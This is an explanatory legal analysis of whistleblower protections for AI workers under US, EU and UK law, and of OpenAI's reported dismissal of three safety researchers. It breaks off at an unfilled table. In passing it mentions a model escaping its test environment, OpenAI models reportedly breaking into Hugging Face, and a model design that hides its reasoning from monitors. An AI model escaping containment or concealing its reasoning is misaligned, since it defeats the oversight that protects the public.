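Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes other federal whistleblower laws that cover particular industries, including nuclear power and airlines, but no such law exists for AI developers.

Federal employees have broader rights under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which lets them report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the act does not cover private companies. However, the defence authorisation act for 2013 protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report the same kind of danger. The researcher in the example might be able to use that law if the company supplied its model to a federal agency, but not if the company did no government work, even if the model were identical.

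Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with OpenAI's July 2026 breach. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body.

### What the AWPA would let workers report

The AWPA would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their job description. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a start-up as well as to OpenAI. It would protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

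An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. The AI must match or exceed the state of the art at the time. A badly protected server holding a new model's weights would qualify. A weakness that let a model escape from its test environment might not, because the model could attack other computers without anyone acquiring it. A worker who foresaw such an escape would probably have to report it as an AI violation.

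An AI violation can be any breach of federal law that relates to AI or happens during its development, deployment or use. Read literally, this might include unpaid overtime at an AI company. But it excludes breaches of state law, even though California and New York have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier AI. This part of the definition would not protect a researcher who reported only that the company had broken its published framework under SB 53.

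Under the AWPA, an AI violation can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature, because the worker would not need to identify a broken law. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* describes the bill as going further than the state versions, which is true of SB 53 but not entirely of New York's general whistleblower law, which already covers such dangers regardless of how the employer responded.

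Under the bill, workers would not have to be right, but they would have to "reasonably" believe that the conduct is a vulnerability or violation. Luskin describes this requirement as good faith, but a sincere belief would not be enough, so a court would look at what the worker actually knew.

### Where they could report it

The AWPA would protect workers who report misconduct to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. It would also protect those who tell a supervisor, or any colleague they reasonably believe has authority to investigate the misconduct or act on it. A worker who reasonably but mistakenly believed a compliance officer had that authority would therefore be protected under the AWPA, but may not be under SB 53. The AWPA would also cover people who testify or help with an official investigation, but not people who go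 to a journalist.

The disclosure must be a "lawful act", which could be a problem if it includes trade secrets. The existing federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to an official applies only to suspected breaches of law. If a researcher used trade secrets to show officials a danger that broke no law, the company might argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The researcher would be safer describing the danger without revealing trade secrets.

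### From complaint to court

Under the AWPA, which uses the same procedure as the law that protects airline workers, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

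The airline law allows only 90 days for the initial complaint, and the AWPA does not set a different deadline. The longer limits that Gitau and colleagues summarise apply to the court case. They give six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten. A dismissed researcher who waited a year before seeing a lawyer might therefore have already missed the deadline for the initial complaint.

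A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. It is less certain whether lost pay would include shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. For an engineer who earns that median, receives half of it in equity and is out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 without shares and about $1.1 million with them. Courts have sometimes treated the value of lost equity as speculative, but that is harder to argue for a listed company, whose shares have a market price.

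No contract or workplace policy could waive a worker's rights under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), and an employer could not make a worker go through arbitration before seeking relief. A former employee in Daniel Kokotajlo's position could sign an exit agreement and still report a danger to a regulator, but could not safely rely on the AWPA to criticise the company in public.

### Applying the AWPA to the skipped tests

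The researcher would face the same difficulty as under SB 53, because missing test results alone might not be a substantial and specific danger. If the early tests had revealed such a danger, cancelling the rest would be a questionable response, and the researcher would have a good claim.

The AWPA would help the product engineer the most, since SB 53 does not protect the engineer when a danger breaks no law. Under the AWPA, the engineer could report the same danger as the researcher, but would first need to learn what the tests had found.

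The evaluator would have protection against the contractor but not against the AI company. The AWPA defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and the AI company pays the contractor. If the evaluator went to a federal regulator, they could file a complaint if the contractor then fired them, but probably not if the AI company ended their access to the model. The bill also protects internal reports only to people at the worker's own employer, so it would not cover an email from the evaluator to the AI company's compliance officer, who might be the best person to stop the launch.

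### The amendments that AIWI and CARMA want

In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a policy research group, proposed a set of amendments. Gitau and colleagues, who wrote them, support the bill but want Congress to close several gaps:

- **Evaluators:** The law would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, paid or unpaid. It would also stop the AI company from retaliating against them.
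- **State law:** Workers could report breaches of state AI laws, including to state officials.
- **Refusing and helping:** Workers could refuse orders they reasonably believed to be illegal, and could help colleagues make a disclosure.
- **Shares:** Double back pay would expressly include equity.
- **Visas:** An employer could not retaliate by withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship. A worker whose immigration status was at risk could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.
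- **Public disclosure:** Workers could go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. Classified information would stay excluded.
- **Penalties:** A company could face a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Individual managers could go to prison.

Gitau and colleagues also want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that "appropriate" has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. The company in the skipped-test example could answer that three weeks of testing was an appropriate response. But they slightly overstate the worker's burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief on both points. Removing the phrase would still help, because a researcher deciding whether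 to report a danger should not have to predict how a judge will assess management's handling of it.

The evaluator amendment would close the clearest gap in the bill. The visa change would also help with a problem that back pay cannot solve, since a worker who has to leave the country may struggle to pursue a case or take another American job. The penalty proposals are more doubtful. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a 1% penalty would be $50 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's $10,000 maximum. But the proposed prison term rises from one year to five if the worker disclosed a substantial and specific danger, so ordinary retaliation against a safety whistleblower could carry the same maximum as retaliation involving violence. Gitau and colleagues expect the criminal penalties to work mainly by deterrence, with few prosecutions.

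They also propose letting courts protect a worker's job while the case continues. This may be less necessary than it seems, because under the airline procedure the Secretary of Labor can order reinstatement after finding reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, and the employer's objection does not suspend the order. An explicit rule would still help workers whose cases have moved to court.

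### Trade secrets and vague standards

The AWPA leaves out the press, which addresses much of AI companies' objection about trade secrets, but not all of it. Recipients could still reveal trade secrets, because the bill does not require them to keep reports confidential and the US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A confidentiality rule for officials would address that risk without reducing workers' protection. The amendment on public disclosure would give companies more reason to worry, because it does not expressly exclude trade secrets.

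Employers can also reasonably complain that parts of the bill are vague. Its definition of AI is so broad that it could cover a company using ordinary machine-learning software, although it excludes common products such as word processors and map navigation. The phrase "appropriately respond" could be as troublesome for employers trying to comply as for workers. "Substantial and specific danger" is easier to defend, because courts have interpreted it for decades in cases about federal employees.

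### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which would regulate frontier AI companies and protect whistleblowers. Its whistleblower section copies most of the AWPA, including the complaint procedure, the remedies and the ban on waivers, but changes what workers can report.

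The draft defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and omits security vulnerabilities, so the definition appears to exclude dangers that break no law. However, the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" described in two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. These paragraphs cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, helping other people use their rights, and refusing illegal orders. A court might let AI workers rely on them or might decide that they still apply only to federal employees. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports of "a violation of federal AI law". If the sponsors want to protect warnings about lawful dangers, they should add those dangers to the definition.

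The draft would also create a federal requirement for developers above SB 53's revenue threshold to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer had committed to the skipped tests in its framework, cancelling them could then break federal law as well, and the researcher and the engineer could both report the breach without proving that the model was dangerous.

Large developers would also have to hire independent, government-licensed verification organisations to audit them. If one of these organisations found that a breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Attorney General within seven days. An evaluator working for such an organisation would have a stronger route to the government than an employee of an ordinary contractor, because the organisation would have to report the risk.

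| | AWPA | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same |
| Illegal conduct | Breaches of federal law connected with AI | The same, plus new federal duties for frontier developers |
| Lawful dangers | Covered if the company failed to respond appropriately | Unclear |
| Security lapses | Covered if someone could acquire advanced AI | No separate protection |
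| Reports to journalists | Not covered | Not covered |
| State AI laws | No pre-emption clause | Blocks state laws on model development for three years |

### What pre-emption would do to state protection

The draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt (override) state law by barring states from keeping or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. General laws, court-made remedies, and rules about what happens once a company has deployed a model would remain in force.

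California's section 1102.5 and the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois should therefore survive, because they apply to every industry. SB 53 is much less likely to survive. Its framework rules concern how companies develop models, and the skipped tests were due before deployment. A court could also find that SB 53's whistleblower rules regulate development, because they apply only to companies that train frontier models. California could answer that the rules regulate employment.

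If SB 53's whistleblower rules no longer applied, the researcher would lose a clear right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no law, and might have only the draft's uncertain cross-reference instead. Covered employees would also lose the anonymous channel and its monthly updates. The engineer would lose less, because they could still use section 1102.5 to report a suspected breach of the new federal framework duty.

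The pre-emption rule, the federal framework and the audit duties would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The whistleblower section has no expiry date, so workers could keep their right to report violations of federal AI law after the most important duties in that law had lapsed.

Supporters of a federal framework disagree about whether this exchange is worthwhile. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft as making the states' approach national, with much higher penalties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption. Congress could avoid most of the problem for whistleblowers by adding the AWPA's definition of a danger to the draft and exempting state whistleblower laws from pre-emption.

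### Where the proposals stand

House members introduced a companion bill to the AWPA, H.R.3460, and more than 20 public-interest organisations urged Congress in June 2025 to pass the legislation, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. But the Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, and PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearings or other activity on it. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in September.

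In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it has to pass. The protections will take effect only if the amendment remains in the final text.

The Great American AI Act was released as a draft for comment before formal introduction, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a note from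 the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers did not expect the bill to leave committee.

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is known to have become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

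## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that every member state must write into national law. It protects people in any industry who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and has its own law, which applies to Google DeepMind's London staff.

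### Who the Directive protects

The Directive protects employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. It also protects former workers, job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment, anyone who works for a contractor or supplier, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Protection does not depend on the person's job, so the product engineer in the skipped-test example has the same rights as the safety researcher.

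To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. They can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, and they keep their protection if they turn out to be wrong. Anyone who knowingly reports false information can face penalties.

### Where a worker can report

A company with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. It has to acknowledge a report within seven days, give the case to an impartial person or department, and tell the whistleblower within three months what it has done or plans to do. Google DeepMind described similar deadlines to the Future of Life Institute. The 50-worker threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer's small European subsidiary might not need a channel.

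Governments must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. But workers can go straight to a national authority, which also has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Even three months may be too slow for a model launch, since the company in the skipped-test example dropped only five weeks of testing.

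The Directive protects people who go public in three situations:

- They reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

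Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, wrote a guide that explains the Directive to AI workers. They suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough to justify going public, but the Directive also requires a report to an authority unless one of the other two situations applies. They also warn that each country has written this rule into its law differently.

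### Secrecy and proof

A worker who makes a protected disclosure is not liable for breaking an NDA or disclosing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the reported breach. They remain liable for any separate crime, such as hacking into a manager's account to get the evidence. Workers cannot sign these rights away, even by agreeing in advance to arbitration.

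The Directive's list of retaliation includes dismissal, poor performance reviews, ostracism, lost income and industry blacklists. Once a worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer must then prove it had "duly justified grounds". Under the AWPA, by contrast, the worker would first have to show that the report contributed to the punishment.

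National laws do not always meet these standards. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 European Commission report that found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including in their protection against retaliation.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. Until Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a worker with a concern about AI had to show that it also involved a breach of another law, such as one on product safety or privacy.

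The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not amend Article 87 of the Act, and the updated timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

The postponement still reduces what some workers can report. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool would fail the high-risk rules may have no breach to report until those rules apply. The delay affects staff at frontier developers much less, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

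Before Article 87 took effect, Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. If a worker is dismissed in a country that has not yet done so, a court might have to decide whether Article 87 alone is enough to protect them.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first in the world for AI workers. AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so its favourable review is not fully independent.

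According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a report goes through these steps:

1. The worker writes a report in any official EU language and attaches documents. They do not have to give a name.
2. The tool provides a secure inbox, where the worker can read messages and answer questions anonymously.
3. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether it has the power to handle the case.
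4. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The tool uses certified encryption. Only three staff members receive the reports, according to AIWI, and they need the worker's consent to share identifying details with third parties.

The AI Office has a separate form for complaints from the public, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. It requires a name and contact details, so a worker who used it by mistake would lose their anonymity.

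The number of people who have used the whistleblower tool is not publicly known. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No public information connects those requests to whistleblowers.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission also depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through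 it, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to a national authority. It is less clear whether a worker could go public if the AI Office did not act in time, because the rule on going public refers to reports made to national authorities. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. A cautious worker might therefore report to both the AI Office and a national authority.

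### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The experts who led the drafting named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. Meta refused to sign the Code.

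Measure 8.3 of the chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. It gives several examples of what this could involve:

- reminding staff every year of the company's whistleblower policy;
- making the policy easy to find, for instance by publishing it;
- having internal channels that staff actually use;
- not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

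Because these are only examples, a signatory that leaves one out has not clearly broken the Code. xAI signed the safety chapter but keeps its whistleblowing policy private.

The example about retaliation is wider than the Directive in one respect, because it covers information about a systemic risk even if nobody has broken a law. But signatories make their commitments to the Commission, so a dismissed worker probably could not sue a company for ignoring this commitment.

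### The skipped tests in Europe

Suppose the three witnesses work in the EU and the model has systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and signatories to the Code promise a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market. No EU rule requires eight weeks of testing, but if the cancelled tests were a necessary part of the risk assessment, the launch would probably breach the Act. Managers could argue that the first three weeks were enough.

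Stopping the tests might not be a breach in itself, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the text published by ETO Agora. The researcher could still report before the launch, because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. A fixed launch date and a list of unfinished tests would be good evidence that a breach was very likely. The engineer would have the same protection but, as in California, would need to know more than the fact that a date had moved.

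The evaluator gains the most from EU law. The Directive covers contractors' staff and lets them report on other organisations they deal with through work. It counts cancelling a contract as retaliation and extends protection to the whistleblower's employer. If the AI company dropped the contractor because the evaluator had gone to a regulator, both could have a claim. The AI company would not have to open its internal channel to the evaluator, though, so the evaluator might have to report to an authority first.

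Any of the three might also consider going public just before the launch, on the ground of imminent danger. Missing test results alone would be a weak basis for that claim, as under SB 53.

### The same launch seen from California

The AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe, so the same launch could breach it even if all the work took place in San Francisco. AIWI confirms that a Californian employee may use the AI Office's tool, but they would not have the EU's protection against retaliation. According to Koivula and Koch, someone who works outside the EU on an EU employment contract does have that protection.

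American law would not fill this gap. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the permitted recipients of reports, and section 1102.5 covers only breaches of American law. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so a researcher who sent test records to the AI Office might have no defence against a lawsuit for breaking an NDA. AIWI notes that the SEC's whistleblower programme might help if the company had misled its shareholders. Otherwise, the researcher would depend on the AI Office keeping their name secret.

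A report to the AI Office could still be worth the risk. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $150 million, compared with $1 million for a breach of SB 53's transparency duties. If the launch also violated the company's published framework, the researcher could report that to California's Attorney General with full protection, and tell the AI Office only what would not reveal trade secrets.

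### Dangers that break no EU rule

Unlike New York's law, the Directive does not protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" that breaks no law. It does cover conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. This might include a company that ran every test it had promised but made the tests so easy that failing was impossible.

The AI Office's tool accepts reports about any activity that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", a wider range than the Directive protects. A worker who used it to report a dangerous but lawful activity would be covered by the tool's confidentiality but might have no legal claim if their employer found out and retaliated.

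The largest gap in protection may involve models that a company uses only internally. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive would protect someone who reported a risk from such a model. If a developer kept its strongest model in-house, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing in November 2026, the danger could grow while workers' right to report it became less certain.

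### British law and Google DeepMind

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is the main whistleblower law for Google DeepMind's staff in London. It protects workers who report crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these. A worker can report a danger even if it breaks no law. The legal obligation can arise under foreign law, so a London researcher could report a breach of the EU's AI Act.

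Since 2013, workers have also had to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest. In *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a complaint about accounts affecting the pay of about 100 managers could pass this test, so a warning about a dangerous AI model should pass it easily.

The danger would be harder to show. The Act covers future harm only if it is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a future breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied the same standard to the skipped tests, the researcher would need reasonable grounds to think that harm would probably follow, which would be difficult for a catastrophe that might have a 5% chance of happening.

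The conditions for protection depend on whom the worker tells. A report to the employer has no extra conditions. The worker can also report to a "prescribed person", an official body that the government has listed for a particular subject, such as the Information Commissioner for data protection. For this, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that body's remit. A report about a dangerous AI model may not fall clearly under any listed subject.

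Workers can also be protected when they speak to a journalist, or to a foreign regulator such as the AI Office. They must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. Normally, they must also have told their employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear punishment if they did. The Act relaxes this last condition for exceptionally serious problems. A DeepMind researcher whose managers had dismissed a warning could therefore be protected when speaking to the press, which California's laws do not expressly offer. An NDA has no effect if it would prevent a protected disclosure.

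The Act covers agency workers and some contractors as well as employees. An evaluator placed inside the AI company by an agency might have a claim against both firms if both largely set the terms of the work. An evaluator who worked in a contracting firm's office, on that firm's terms, could probably claim only against that firm. The Act leaves out most volunteers, job applicants and people who run their own businesses, all of whom the EU Directive covers.

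Recent UK reform has done little for AI workers. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of reportable wrongdoing from April 2026. Campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower, which would be a much larger change. A simpler step would be to designate the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as a prescribed person. Its experts could judge whether three weeks of testing was enough, but could not order the company to finish the rest.

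## Dismissals and how retaliation is proved

A company that dismisses a whistleblower will usually give some other reason, such as poor performance or a breach of its rules. Under the main American whistleblower laws, the worker does not have to disprove that reason.

### What each side has to prove

Suppose the safety researcher in the skipped-test example emails a manager to say that the shortened testing breaks the company's published safety framework. Six weeks later, the company dismisses the researcher for copying test logs to a personal account. A claim under California's section 1102.5 would depend on five questions:

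1. Was the email a protected disclosure? It was if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. It doesn't matter that the manager already knew about the tests. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a worker can disclose something the recipient already knows.
2. Did the people behind the dismissal know about the email? An anonymous report can make this hard to prove.
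3. Did the company harm the researcher? Dismissal plainly counts, while a cool performance review might not.
4. Did the email contribute to the dismissal? Timing, messages between managers and the treatment of other staff who copied logs would all be evidence.
5. Would the company have dismissed the researcher even without the email?

The researcher has to show that the answer to each of questions 1 to 4 is more likely yes than no. The company has to prove its answer to question 5 by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard. If a jury thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed anyone who copied the logs, the researcher should win. If the jury was nearly certain of it, the company should win, even if managers were also angry about the email.

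The California Supreme Court confirmed this division of the burden in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, had reported his supervisor for allegedly telling him to mix the wrong colours to get slow-selling stock off the shelves. PPG said it dismissed him for poor performance. A lower court rejected his claim because he could not show that this reason was false, but the Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to.

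SB 53 sets the same burdens for covered employees. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code may also help workers, because it creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected conduct. Its wording appears to cover reports under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption.

The federal contributing-factor test, which applies under Sarbanes-Oxley and would apply under the AWPA, works in nearly the same way. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court decided that a worker does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. A manager who bore no grudge could still break the law by dismissing someone because their reports had made them awkward to work with. The test has limits, though. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial in the same case because the judge had told jurors that a report could count if it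 merely "tended to affect" the decision.

### When the worker has also broken a secrecy rule

If a worker breached confidentiality, the employer can readily argue that it would have dismissed them anyway. This argument is strongest when the law does not protect the disclosure at all. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with its internal controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because a newspaper is not among the recipients the law lists.

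The outcome is less certain when a worker reports to a permitted recipient but breaks a rule while collecting evidence. Courts tend to look at how the worker got the documents, whether they were necessary for the report, and who else saw them. Copying a few test logs to show a lawyer is much easier to defend than downloading a model's source code.

How the company treated others who broke the same rule also matters. If half the safety team kept logs on personal accounts and the company dismissed only the researcher who had complained, it would struggle to prove that it was just enforcing a rule. The researcher could also argue that the company found the copied logs only because the complaint prompted it to look.

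### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on OpenAI teams focused on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad behaviour, so a design that hides the reasoning removes a safety check.

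The account below of events in September comes from the Journal's reporting, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

- **Late August 2026:** METR, an outside evaluator, published its report on the Hugging Face breach. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation.
- **September:** An article described Astra, a new OpenAI model, as having a design that improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
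- **1 October:** OpenAI dismissed all three, and the Journal broke the news.
- **7 October:** An OpenAI research leader defended the decision in a memo to staff.
- **8 October:** The three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and gave their own accounts on X.
- **9 October:** OpenAI replied publicly.
- **23 October:** The Journal's account of the Signal chats was in wide circulation.
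- **29 October:** Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals.

### What the researchers say

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The dispute may therefore be about whether he removed enough, and who had the right to decide.

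Korbak said that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He added in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. METR declined to comment for an NPR story carried by WNYC.

Wang, whose case has little to do with outside groups, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. This explains why she still had access, but does not show whether she read the executive's email after she no longer needed to.

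In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and continue supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They said little about getting their jobs back. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

### What OpenAI says

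On the day of the dismissals, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct. It later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

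The company has consistently denied punishing dissent. Its reply to the letter, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), cites "a thorough investigation". The research leader wrote in the memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, presents the memo as a response to the letter. OpenAI dates the memo to the day before the researchers posted the letter, so its leaders had presumably received a copy privately.

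The most serious allegation comes from press reports. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the Journal's first report that the three researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal later reported that OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood had worked with METR on the breach investigation, so some contact with its staff was part of an approved project. The public does not know whether the alleged exchanges with Greenblatt were part of that project.

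OpenAI reportedly found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. Many people use that setting for privacy, so it is weak evidence of a leak. But the setting may have deleted records that could have proved either side right.

OpenAI has not published the messages, the findings of its investigation, or the rules it says the three broke. The quoted statements accuse them of mishandling information but do not say what the information was or who received it. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

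### The letter from Congress

Representative Greg Casar of Texas led the House Democrats' letter, which called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

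The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring.

Good answers to these questions would show whether OpenAI applied its rules consistently. But the signatories belonged to the minority party in the House and could not force OpenAI to respond. As of early December 2026, there is no known published reply, lawsuit by the researchers, or regulatory action over the dismissals.

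The lack of a lawsuit so far means little, because a worker generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Devin Kim sued xAI about nine months after it dismissed him. The researchers could also settle privately or go to arbitration, and the public might never hear of it.

### Whether the public facts support a claim

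The table applies the California test to what is known about the three researchers.

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
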